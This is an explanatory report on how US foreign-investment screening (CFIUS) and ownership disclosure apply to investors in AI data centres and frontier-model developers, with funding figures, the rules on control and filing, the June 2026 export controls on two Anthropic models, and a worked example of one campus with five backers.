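# Foreign-investment screening and ownership disclosure for AI data centres and frontier models

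## Who pays for AI data centres and models, and why governments check the money

Foreign-investment screening is the procedure by which a government examines a foreign investor's purchase of a business, or of a stake in one, and decides whether the deal endangers national security. The government can clear the deal, attach conditions or block it. Ownership disclosure is a separate duty, under which a company or an investor tells an authority who really stands behind a stake. Governments had both tools long before AI companies needed outside money on today's scale. They now apply them to two kinds of business: the companies that own AI data centres, buildings full of specialised chips for training and running AI models, and the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Some legislatures define a frontier model by the computation that goes into training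 it, for example more than 10^26 operations.)

### How much money

The largest builders of data centres are four American technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending they have told investors to expect for 2026 and gets $720-740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195-205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135-145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this buys AI equipment, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Oracle, a fifth builder, expects to spend $90-95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 total for five companies at as much as $828 billion.

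These companies pay for much of the building out of earnings, but they have also begun to borrow heavily. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the biggest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash. They would have to cover that shortfall from reserves, loans or new investors.

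Model developers rely much more on outside investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $30 billion in early 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, and Anthropic sold a further $26.0 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). These sales brought the company more than $210 billion in a single year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 but then had difficulty raising more. According to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, the company wanted $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least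 $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open.

Some of this money belongs to foreign states. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns; the Gulf monarchies, Singapore, Norway and China have the biggest. Global SWF (2026), a data firm that tracks these funds, public pension funds and central banks, counted $278 billion of investment by state-owned investors in 2025, across 562 deals, with 47% of the money going to the United States. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* reports the firm's figure for AI and digitalisation that year, which is just under a quarter of the total. Global SWF's annual summary also gives a much smaller figure of $21 billion for AI over six years. The two figures can't measure the same thing, and the smaller one presumably leaves out data centres and other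 digital infrastructure, so any "sovereign share of AI" depends on which category is counted.

State-owned investors have kept up their pace in 2026. In July, Global SWF (2026) counted $143.6 billion of their deals over six months, including a record $53.9 billion from Gulf funds, which favoured technology. By the end of September, funds from the Middle East and North Africa had invested $102 billion, almost 30% of it in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). The same article puts investment by other sovereign and public pension funds at $160 billion.

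These sums are smaller than the construction budgets. State investors put about $262 billion into assets of every kind in those nine months, while the four big American builders spent more than $515 billion on capital projects alone. Sovereign money matters more in the funding rounds of private AI companies. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) finds that the largest rounds, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the data company Databricks, no longer close without it. Sovereign funds had backed 62% of the private companies worth more than $50 billion at the end of 2025, against 7% of those worth $1-2 billion. It is harder to tell how much of each round the funds paid for. The report's headline total, $404 billion over eighteen months, includes the full value of every deal in which a sovereign fund took part, so a fund that supplied a twentieth of a $10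 billion round adds $10 billion to the total.

### The forms the money takes

The simplest way to back AI is to buy shares in a model developer. Depending on the contract, the shares may come with a vote, a board seat, regular briefings, or only a claim on future profits. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round. In Anthropic's private sale in November, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, paid the same $83 a share as the public, but their shares carry no vote, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026).

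Investors can also buy shares in a data-centre operator, which builds and runs the buildings and rents out space or computing power, usually to many customers. One purchase can therefore link the investor to several AI companies. GIC, for example, has a stake in Vantage Data Centers.

An investor that wants to own part of one campus but none of the operator can invest through a project company, whose only business is that campus. The operator and its backers share ownership of the company, lenders rely on the campus's rent for repayment, and if the project fails, most of the loss stays within the company. GIC's $15 billion American joint venture with the operator Equinix uses a similar arrangement for a group of sites. Many such projects are greenfield investments, in which the investor builds a new facility or business instead of buying into an existing one. Data centres accounted for over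 $270 billion of greenfield projects worldwide in 2025, more than a fifth of the total value, according to IE University. The distinction matters legally because many screening laws are based on the purchase of an existing business.

Lenders finance the same buildings without owning them. Besides bonds and bank loans, borrowers now use private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly. A lender has no vote, but its contract can forbid the borrower to sell assets or take on more debt, and the lender may be able to seize the campus if the borrower stops paying. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion through a mix of debt and new shares. OpenAI also intends to borrow, but the main rating agencies have not yet rated it, which tends to make loans more expensive.

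Leasing a data centre moves the cost of building it onto another company's balance sheet. Oracle, for example, builds data centres for OpenAI and Meta, which pay for the capacity over time. It reports $664 billion of contracted future revenue across all its customers. A lease gives neither company a stake in the other, but the tenant's models and data still sit in the landlord's building, on machines that the landlord may control.

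Much of the money also comes through pooled funds, in which a manager raises the money and picks the investments. Investors who supply money but don't manage it are called limited partners. CFA Institute (2026) describes a large example, the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which set out to buy control of the operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The partnership's backers include state funds from Singapore, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi.

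Each layer of ownership makes it harder to identify the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls a stake, whatever name it is held in. Even specialists disagree about how to classify MGX, an Abu Dhabi vehicle for AI investments that has put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Global SWF counts MGX's deals as part of Mubadala, the older Abu Dhabi fund that helped to found it, while IE University lists the two as separate investors. A reviewer checking how much of the AI industry one government has a stake in would get a different answer from each source.

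### What a reviewer looks for

Reviewers care about what an investor could do with a stake, and the size of the stake is only a rough guide to that. Four kinds of risk come up often.

Control is the power, used or not, to decide important matters of a business. It can come with a minority stake. For example, a shareholder with 10% and a veto over the annual budget could stop a developer from buying chips. The American government's push to move TikTok's US operations, which had a Chinese parent, into a domestically controlled company shows how far a state may go when it dislikes who holds this power. A passive investment, by contrast, brings a financial return but no board seat, special access to information or say in sensitive decisions. State investors are passive less often than they used to be. George, in *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will own megatrends shaping economy*, reports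 the consultancy PwC's view that they are increasingly "taking controlling positions with operational roles". IE University's deal list is consistent with this, since the sovereign fund was a sponsor or anchor investor, rather than just one minority holder among many, in more than half of the 72 transactions above $1 billion.

Access is a more technical worry. A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without the developer's permission. An investor whose engineers work inside the company, or who can enter the server hall, has easier access than an outsider to that file, to customers' data and to the chips themselves. American export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. A foreign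 owner of a data centre could therefore rent out remote use of chips that its customers could not lawfully import.

An investor can also learn valuable information without access to any of this. Suppose a state fund buys into a company that builds data centres for several model developers, and the fund's representative receives the construction schedule and the customer list. The fund now knows where the sites are, how much power each will draw, and which developer is about to expand. That information is useful intelligence for a rival government and commercially valuable to a rival company.

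The last risk is that a backer gains leverage over the company. OpenAI, for example, spends billions of dollars more than it earns each month, and its latest funding round has fallen short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* names MGX and the Japanese group SoftBank among the existing backers in talks to put in more. Nothing suggests that either has made improper demands, but a company that can't easily replace a backer has reason to listen to it, whatever the shareholders' agreement provides. A backer can also hurt a company unintentionally by withdrawing. Khaleej Times reports that budget deficits after the Iran war may lead Kuwait and Qatar to draw on their state funds. A stock-market listing reduces dependence on such backers. Anthropic raised more from the public in November than in any of its private rounds.

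An investor can pose some of the four risks without posing the others. A lender has no vote but may have great leverage over the borrower. A limited partner in a large fund may have neither a vote nor leverage but still receive reports that list the fund's sites and customers.

### Three kinds of rule

Governments respond to these risks with inbound screening, outbound investment rules and ownership disclosure. Inbound screening covers foreign investment into a country. The US reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs.

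Suppose a foreign state fund wants to buy 8% of an American data-centre operator. If the operator deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, it is a TID (technology, infrastructure and data) US business, and CFIUS can review some stakes in it even if they give the investor no control. The parties can file a short declaration or a longer notice. If CFIUS finds a risk that conditions would resolve, the parties can accept those conditions in a binding mitigation agreement, and the deal goes ahead. If they file nothing, the purchase is a non-notified transaction, which CFIUS may find and examine later. A fund that often invests in America can apply to the Known Investor Program, through which CFIUS vets investors in advance so that their later filings move faster.

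Outbound investment rules apply to a country's own investors rather than foreign ones. They require investors to report certain investments abroad, or prohibit those investments. The standard case is an American venture fund that wants to buy shares in a Chinese model developer. The government fears that the fund's money, and the advice and contacts that come with it, will strengthen a rival.

Inbound screening and outbound rules can stop a deal, while disclosure rules only oblige a company or investor to name the owner of a stake. Any further step needs some other legal power. Disclosure still matters to screeners because they can't judge an investor they can't identify, and investors volunteer little information. IE University found 23 transactions between July 2024 and December 2025 in which two or more sovereign funds invested together. The public learned how much each fund had paid in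 only one of them, the purchase of a share in the German grid operator TenneT Germany.

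## Which AI investments the United States can review

CFIUS can review a foreign investment only if it fits one of three categories in the law, and some very large AI investments fit none of them. The law consists of section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565) and Treasury regulations in Parts 800 and 802 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For decades CFIUS reviewed only deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. In 2018 Congress added certain non-controlling stakes in sensitive businesses and certain purchases and leases of land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

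### Deals that give control

Control means power over a business's important matters. The *Control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations lists ten kinds. For an AI company, the most likely to come up are the annual budget, large capital spending, significant contracts, the choice of senior managers, and the rules on who may see confidential technical information. The power can come from votes, board seats, a contract, or an informal understanding among several shareholders.

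No fixed ownership percentage determines whether a foreign investor controls a company. In one of Treasury's worked examples, a foreign fund gains control by buying 7% of a company together with the right to terminate its significant contracts. In another, a 9% holder has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A 13% holder with one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over selling the whole company or a right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. A 20% holder that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive does not have control either. By the reasoning of the first example, a foreign investor with 7% of a model developer would control it if the investor could cancel the developer's main cloud contract.

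A foreign buyer that gains control of a company can't avoid CFIUS review by promising not to use that control for a time. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign buyer takes half of a company's shares and agrees not to vote them for ten years, and CFIUS can still review the purchase. The regulations exempt holdings of 10% or less, but only if the investor buys solely for passive investment, and an investor that gets a board seat loses the exemption.

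This part of the law applies to every industry. A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, so CFIUS can always review a foreign takeover of an American data-centre operator, whatever the operator stores and for whom.

### Smaller stakes in sensitive businesses

In a TID US business, a stake without control is reviewable under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment* section if it brings at least one of three rights:

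- a board seat, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- access to the company's material non-public technical information;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

There is no minimum size for a reviewable investment. The United States can review a 4% stake that comes with an observer's seat, or one whose owner the company must consult before it licenses a critical technology. It cannot review a 7% stake bought on the open market with no special rights.

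The right to technical information covers only details about critical technologies or critical infrastructure. In an example under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material nonpublic technical information*, a company tells its investor that it has finished a prototype but gives no technical details, and this doesn't count. News that a training run has ended would presumably not count either, but the training method would if the model is a critical technology. If a developer is a TID US business only because it holds sensitive personal data, an investor could apparently receive details of its models without bringing the stake under review.

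AI companies raise money repeatedly, and each round needs its own analysis. If CFIUS has cleared a 4% stake with an observer's seat, the investor can later buy another 5% without a new review, as long as it gets no new rights. CFIUS can review the second purchase if it brings a board seat. Once CFIUS has cleared an investor's purchase of direct control, that investor can buy the rest of the company without another review.

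CFIUS lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as excepted foreign states. An "excepted investor" from one of them can take a board seat in a TID US business without review, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives the investor control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum excepted ownership* requires qualifying owners to hold a majority of a company whose shares trade mainly on an American or excepted country's exchange, and at least 80% of any other entity. A private fund registered in London would therefore not qualify if a Gulf state owned 30% of it.

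### Funds and lenders

State investors often come in as limited partners. Even if a foreign limited partner sits on the fund's advisory committee, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* keeps its indirect stake out of review under several conditions. A manager that is not a foreign person must run the fund exclusively. The partner must not be able to approve or veto investments, or unilaterally choose the manager, dismiss it or set its pay. The partner must also get no technical information from the companies the fund owns and have none of the other rights that make a small stake reviewable.

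Whether CFIUS can review a limited partner's investment depends on the partner's rights, not the size of its contribution. In one of Treasury's examples, two limited partners each hold 49% of a partnership, but the general partner, with 2%, alone controls it. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. The state funds of Singapore, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi that back the AI Infrastructure Partnership could therefore fall inside or outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, depending on their rights under the partnership agreement.

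An ordinary loan is also not reviewable by itself, even if a foreign bank takes security over an American data-centre company's assets and forbids the company to sell them. CFIUS will accept a filing only when default, or something like it, creates a significant possibility that the lender will get control or one of the sensitive rights. Even then, a bank in a lending syndicate is exempt if it can't act against the borrower without the consent of the syndicate's American majority. A loan with features of ownership loses the protection given to ordinary loans. In one example, a loan to a TID US business is reviewable from the start because the lender may appoint one of fifteen directors and collect dividends.

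Start-ups often raise money through debt that converts into shares later. In deciding whether to treat this debt as shares before it converts, CFIUS considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor can bring it about, and whether the eventual stake can already be calculated. It may treat the debt as shares at once if a foreign investor can choose to convert it into half of the company after six months. If the debt converts into an unknown number of shares, and only on an event outside the investor's control, CFIUS doesn't do so until the event is near.

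### When a data centre is a TID business

For small stakes, then, much depends on whether the data centre's owner is a TID US business. The regulations define critical infrastructure by a closed list, *Appendix A to part 800* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The only data centres it names are those "collocated at a submarine cable landing point, landing station, or termination station", so a large inland campus in Texas or Ohio doesn't qualify.

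A data-centre campus may still qualify as critical infrastructure because of something else on its site. The list includes internet exchange points that support public peering, telecommunications services that directly serve certain military bases, power plants that form part of the bulk-power system (roughly, the high-voltage grid and the generators it relies on), and storage connected to that system. Developers who build power stations and batteries alongside their servers may therefore become critical-infrastructure businesses without intending to.

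ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* describes a 2025 executive order that makes AI data centres on Energy Department sites "critical defense facilities", and a May 2026 bill, H.R. 8711, that would have the federal cybersecurity agency identify data centres to treat as critical infrastructure. These labels serve other purposes, and neither measure changes the appendix that CFIUS applies.

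Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, but using them does not by itself make a data centre operator a TID US business. To qualify through critical technology, a business has to produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop it. In one of Treasury's examples in the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer that buys a controlled component and installs it in an uncontrolled product, checking only that it fits, is not a TID US business. An operator that buys racks of chips and switches them on is in much the same position, but an operator that designs its own controlled chips is not.

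Sensitive personal data is the most likely basis for review. A company qualifies as a TID US business if it maintains or collects such data, directly or indirectly. In one example, a medical device maker has a contractor gather health information on the maker's five million customers and keep it on the contractor's servers, and both companies qualify. A cloud company that runs servers holding a hospital chain's records resembles the contractor. A landlord that supplies only floor space, power and cooling is harder to classify, since the tenant owns and runs the machines.

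### Land near sensitive sites

CFIUS can also review some purchases of land with no business on it. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), this power covers purchases, leases and concessions at or near specified airports, ports, military installations and other sensitive government facilities. Part 802 sets out which sites count and how close to them a property must be for the power to apply.

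This power is relevant to data centres because they need large plots and often have to be built where the grid has spare capacity. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), an October guide for developers, recommends checking a site against the list of military installations at the planning stage and keeping a record of the analysis. The list can be incomplete. According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury decided in 2022 that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added more bases to the list.

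### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary, but companies have a reason to file because CFIUS clearance limits what the government can do about a deal later, while an unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* section makes filing compulsory in two situations.

One filing requirement involves foreign governments. The parties must file if a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor. For the investor, this means at least 25% of the votes in the American business, and for the state, at least 49% of the votes in the investor, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest*. A wholly state-owned fund that buys 24% therefore has no duty to file under this rule. If a general partner runs the investing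 entity, the state has a substantial interest only if it holds at least 49% of the general partner. Governments of the excepted states do not trigger the duty.

The parties must also file if the American company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need an export licence to send to the investor. The test depends on the home country of the investor and of anyone who owns a large enough share of it. In Treasury's example, an American manufacturer is bought by a company from a country to which it could export without a licence. The parties must still file because 25% of the buyer belongs to a national of a country for which a licence is required. A small stake with none of the sensitive rights falls outside this rule even if the technology is tightly controlled.

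Before October 2020, the export-control rule depended on whether the American company had links to any of 27 designated industries. The Treasury Department then replaced that list with the licence test. Two of the examples under the current rule still use the old list, so a reader who relied on them would reach the wrong answer.

Excepted investors don't have to file under the export-control rule, and funds under exclusively American management are largely exempt from both filing rules. A few export-licence exceptions also remove the duty to file, including one for encryption. Writing encryption code can be enough to make a software company a critical-technology business, and this exception often spares its investors a mandatory filing.

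The parties must file either the short declaration or the longer notice at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to ArentFox Schiff. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advised clients in September to determine early in a deal whether critical technology is involved. Most industries can do this by looking up a product on a list, but for model developers the answer has changed with government policy.

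### Model developers and the June 2026 export controls

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical technologies* list covers weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens, items that the Commerce Department controls for reasons such as national security or regional stability, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It does not list AI models as such, so a frontier model is a critical technology only if the government has placed an export control on it of a kind the list covers.

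In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it. The rule may still require some foreign investors to file, because the duty to file depends on whether an export "would" need authorisation, and an unenforced rule remains law until the government repeals it. A cautious lawyer would check whether a developer's weights are still on the control list before advising a foreign investor that it need not file.

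On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered exports of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June Commerce stopped requiring a licence to export Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

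These controls applied only to Anthropic. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a request. A request creates no licence requirement, so it gave OpenAI's investors no new duty to file.

For Anthropic, the consequences depend on the letter's legal basis. Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, section 1758, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies, and a technology controlled under that section is a critical technology for CFIUS. The second is an export rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Controls under the second provision are not on CFIUS's list, so if Commerce had used it alone, the letter would not have affected foreign investment.

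Anthropic was probably a critical-technology business for eighteen days, when exporting the two models to any foreign investor would have needed a licence. A Japanese or Emirati investor that signed an agreement for a board seat in that period would have had to file, even for a 1% stake, but British and Canadian excepted investors would not. The regulations fix a technology's status when the parties reach a binding agreement (or take an equivalent step). Anthropic's two biggest share sales of 2026, in May and November, both fell outside the period.

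An investor probably had to file, but the letter's legality was in doubt. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* provides for a regular interagency process to identify the technologies that section 1758 covers. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, said that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that such letters follow a different process from licences. Members of Congress questioned this use of the law in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. If a court had agreed that Commerce exceeded its authority, there might never have been a valid control under section 1758, or any duty to file. An investor could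 hardly have relied on that argument when it faced a penalty as large as its investment.

The withdrawal ended the duty to file insofar as it came from the June letter, but perhaps not permanently. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reserved the right to revisit the decision if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. A new letter could therefore create a duty to file during a negotiation, without prior public rulemaking.

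CFIUS's power to review changed much less in June than the duty to file did. A developer whose chatbot stores health information about millions of Americans is very likely already a TID US business because of that data. CFIUS can review a foreign board seat at such a company with or without export controls, and a state-owned fund that buys 25% of it must file.

### What falls outside

The largest exclusion is for greenfield investment. In Treasury's example, a foreign company sets up an American subsidiary, arranges finance, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. Because the company has not acquired an existing US business, CFIUS can't review the project unless the land is near a listed site. The same reasoning would apply to a foreign AI company that opened a laboratory in San Francisco, recruited American researchers and built its own data centre.

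The exclusion no longer applies once there is a business to buy. A start-up that has incorporated, hired people, made plans and rented an office already counts as a business, so CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of it. CFIUS can also review a joint venture as an acquisition if the American partner contributes land, equipment, intellectual property and other intangible assets that together make up a business, but not if the American partner contributes only land and equipment and the foreign partner contributes money and managers.

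Data-centre projects often fall between these examples. A bare field with a transformer on it is probably not a business, but a project company with employees, a power contract and a signed tenant probably is, even if construction has not started. A foreign investor that joins early may therefore avoid a review that the same stake would trigger a year later.

Contracts are also outside review. Under Treasury's examples, a foreign buyer may buy an American arms factory's entire annual output, or license its technology, without making a reviewable investment. A long-term contract for all of an American data centre's computing power seems similar. So does buying software without the customers, brand or staff of the company that wrote it, which suggests that even the outright sale of a model's weights would not count as acquiring a US business. The government would have to rely on export controls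 to stop such a sale.

In its America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 2025, the Trump administration promised to seek stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield investments and to restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI. Congress had not acted on the memorandum by late August 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported then that some members still worried that Chinese investments in new operations fell outside the law, and that the pending bills concerned farmland, bans on some investments by foreign adversaries, and CFIUS's membership. The Commerce Department had separately considered a rule on foreign equipment in data centres but had issued no draft by June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026).

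Some states have moved faster. Since July 2026 Florida has forbidden public electric utilities from knowingly supplying large facilities that "foreign entities of concern" own or control, and it presumes control at a 25% stake. Arkansas prohibits certain foreign parties from controlling data centres, and Texas has considered a state version of CFIUS. These laws depend on who owns the site, so they can apply to new buildings as well as acquired ones. Florida's law targets a short list of countries and wouldn't affect most Gulf, European or Japanese investment.

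### One campus and five backers

In an invented example that combines the rules, an American developer is building a $10 billion AI campus inland, far from any listed site. Its project company already has land, staff, a power contract and tenants. The company will run the servers that store the medical details of three million Americans for one tenant's health chatbot, so it is a TID US business. It makes no controlled technology. Shareholders supply $4 billion and lenders $6 billion.

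| Backer | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state's wholly owned fund, 30% of the votes and a board seat | Yes | Yes, at least 30 days before closing | The board seat makes the stake reviewable; 30% is above the 25% limit for state-owned investors |
| Canadian pension fund, 9% and no special rights | No | No | The stake is passive and under 10%, with none of the three rights |
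| Foreign insurer, limited partner in a US-run fund that owns part of the campus | No | No | The American manager makes all decisions, and the insurer gets no technical information |
| Foreign bank, ordinary secured loan | Not unless default is near | No | A loan is not an investment in the business until it threatens to become one |
| Foreign company building its own data centre next door | No, unless the land is near a listed site | No | It buys no US business, and filings about land are voluntary |

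Without the chatbot as a tenant, the campus might not be a TID US business. In that case, CFIUS could review the Gulf fund's $1.2 billion stake only if the stake gave the fund control, for example through a veto over the annual budget, and filing would still be voluntary. With the chatbot as a tenant, cutting the stake to 24% would remove the fund's duty to file, but CFIUS could still review the investment.

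CFIUS cannot review the Canadian fund's investment because it is passive, and the same would be true of a Japanese fund investing on the same terms. Nationality would matter if the funds asked for an observer's seat. CFIUS could then review the Japanese fund's investment but not the Canadian fund's, provided the Canadian fund met the ownership conditions.

The insurer would lose its protection from review if the fund's agreement let it veto investments. The neighbouring company could lose its protection if it bought a half-finished project, with its staff and contracts, instead of an empty field. The bank would become open to review if the campus found too few tenants and stopped paying its loan. CFIUS might then have to consider whether a foreign lender should own the campus when few other buyers wanted it.

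## What investors must disclose in a US filing

The Gulf fund in the campus example must file because it is buying 30% of a company that keeps sensitive personal data. It can file either a declaration, which CFIUS expects to be no longer than about five pages, or a far more detailed notice. Section 800.404 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists what a declaration must contain, and section 800.502 does the same for a notice.

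Filing a declaration, the short form, doesn't always save work. According to CFIUS's *Filing Guidance*, the committee asked for a full notice after 23% of the declarations it received between 2022 and 2024. An investor with a complex ownership structure may therefore prefer to start with the notice.

### The deal and the investor's rights

In a declaration, the parties explain the deal's purpose and structure and state its total value. They list the investor's voting and economic interests separately, because an investor with few votes can still receive most of the profit. Both figures include the holdings of the investor's affiliates, so the Gulf fund would have to report its full 30% even if it bought half of that stake through a sister company.

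The parties must also disclose all sources of financing. If a Chinese bank had lent the Gulf fund most of its $1.2 billion, a reviewer would want to know what the bank could demand in return. In a notice, the parties name every financial institution involved, including advisers and underwriters.

Next, the parties state whether the investor will get a board or observer's seat, technical information, a role in sensitive decisions, or any right that could amount to control. CFIUS needs these answers to decide whether it can review the deal. If the investor will get a board seat, the parties describe the board before and after the deal. In a notice, they also attach the documents that set the quorum and any special voting rules. These rules can matter more than the number of seats. For example, if the campus company's board can't meet without the Gulf fund's director, that director can block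 a decision by not attending.

A notice must include every partnership, integration or side agreement relating to the deal. A side agreement, often called a side letter, typically gives one investor terms the others don't have, such as a quarterly tour of the server halls or first claim on spare computing power. CFIUS lists missing side letters among the common causes of delay.

The parties may also stipulate that CFIUS has jurisdiction. If they do, they can no longer dispute it, but CFIUS must accept their notice or comment on it within ten business days. The Gulf fund would lose little by stipulating this, because its board seat already makes the stake reviewable. It has more reason to hesitate before stipulating that the deal is "foreign government-controlled", since 30% of the votes and one seat may not amount to control.

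### Who stands behind the investor

The fund might buy its stake through a Luxembourg company created for the purpose and owned by a holding company at home. In either form of filing, the parties must supply charts that show every parent up to the ultimate one, with its place of incorporation, main place of business and percentage of votes and profits. CFIUS does not regard a shell company as the actual party in interest, and it advises the parties to identify the parent that is. It also recommends that the percentages for each private company add up to 100. If the parties left out a Chinese investor that owned a fifth of the holding company, the percentages for that company would add up to only 80.

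If the ultimate parent is a private company, the parties name its owners. If it is listed on a stock exchange, they name only shareholders with more than 5%. In a declaration, they also have to report government stakes of any size. For example, if a foreign state held 3% of a listed Japanese parent, the parties would have to report that stake and any rights attached to it.

In a notice, the parties must also report any power a government has to appoint the investor's directors or senior officers, and any claim on the investor that might arise from a loan. They must disclose other special powers, such as a "golden share", which typically gives its holder a veto however small the share. The Gulf fund would report that the state owns all of it and, for example, that a decree lets the head of state choose its board. A reviewer can use this to judge whether the fund makes its own investment decisions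 or carries out a ministry's.

A notice also includes personal details for each director and officer of the investor and its parents, and for anyone who owns 5% or more of the investor or its ultimate parent. CFIUS receives each person's curriculum vitae, any aliases, date and place of birth, passport and national identity numbers, and details of past service in a foreign government or military, except in the lower ranks. Agencies need this detail to match people reliably against their own records. For a state fund, the people covered may include ministers or members of a ruling family. The personal data go into a separate document with limited distribution, and incomplete sets are another frequent cause of delay. The parties to a declaration supply none of these identifiers, though they give the nationality of individual owners.

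### The American business

The American company must list all its locations by address or by coordinates to at least the fourth decimal place, which is precise to about ten metres. Agencies can then see how close each one is to a military base or other sensitive site. The company also states whether it makes critical technology, runs infrastructure on CFIUS's list or holds sensitive personal data, and gives details if it does. The campus company would report medical data on three million people.

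In a notice, the company must explain why it keeps the data, who decides how they are used, whether it sells them and how long it keeps them. The investor must disclose any plan to change these practices. The parties also attach the company's cybersecurity plan, if it has one. A reviewer can use the plan to judge how easily someone the investor sends into the company could reach the data.

Filings cover the company's government work because a foreign owner might learn about it or interrupt it. A declaration lists federal contracts from the past three years, or ten years if the contract gave access to personal information about government staff. It also covers classified contracts and any money from the Defense or Energy Department in the past five years. In a notice, the company also identifies any products or services for which it knows it is an agency's only qualified source.

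The company gives the export classification of its products. In a notice, it also explains how it reached any classification that the government has not confirmed, because a company that misclassifies its technology may also misjudge whether it had to file. The investor states whether it plans to close or move American facilities, end government contracts or sell only abroad. A plan to reserve a third of the campus's computing power for an AI company in the Gulf would not quite fit any of these categories, so a reviewer might find it only in a side letter.

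### The facts that matter most for AI

The Treasury Department wrote both lists in 2020, and neither has an entry for model weights, chip inventories or tenants. The parties either report such facts under a broader heading or wait for CFIUS to ask about them.

For a model developer, the most important fact to disclose is who may see the weights and training methods. The parties must report whether an investor will have access to "material nonpublic technical information", but that term is defined so narrowly that a developer whose models are not under export control could truthfully answer no, even if the investor's engineers were going to work beside its training team. CFIUS partly fills this gap by recommending that companies describe any AI research, including work that is not yet commercial or not central to the business, and it often asks for this later if they leave it out.

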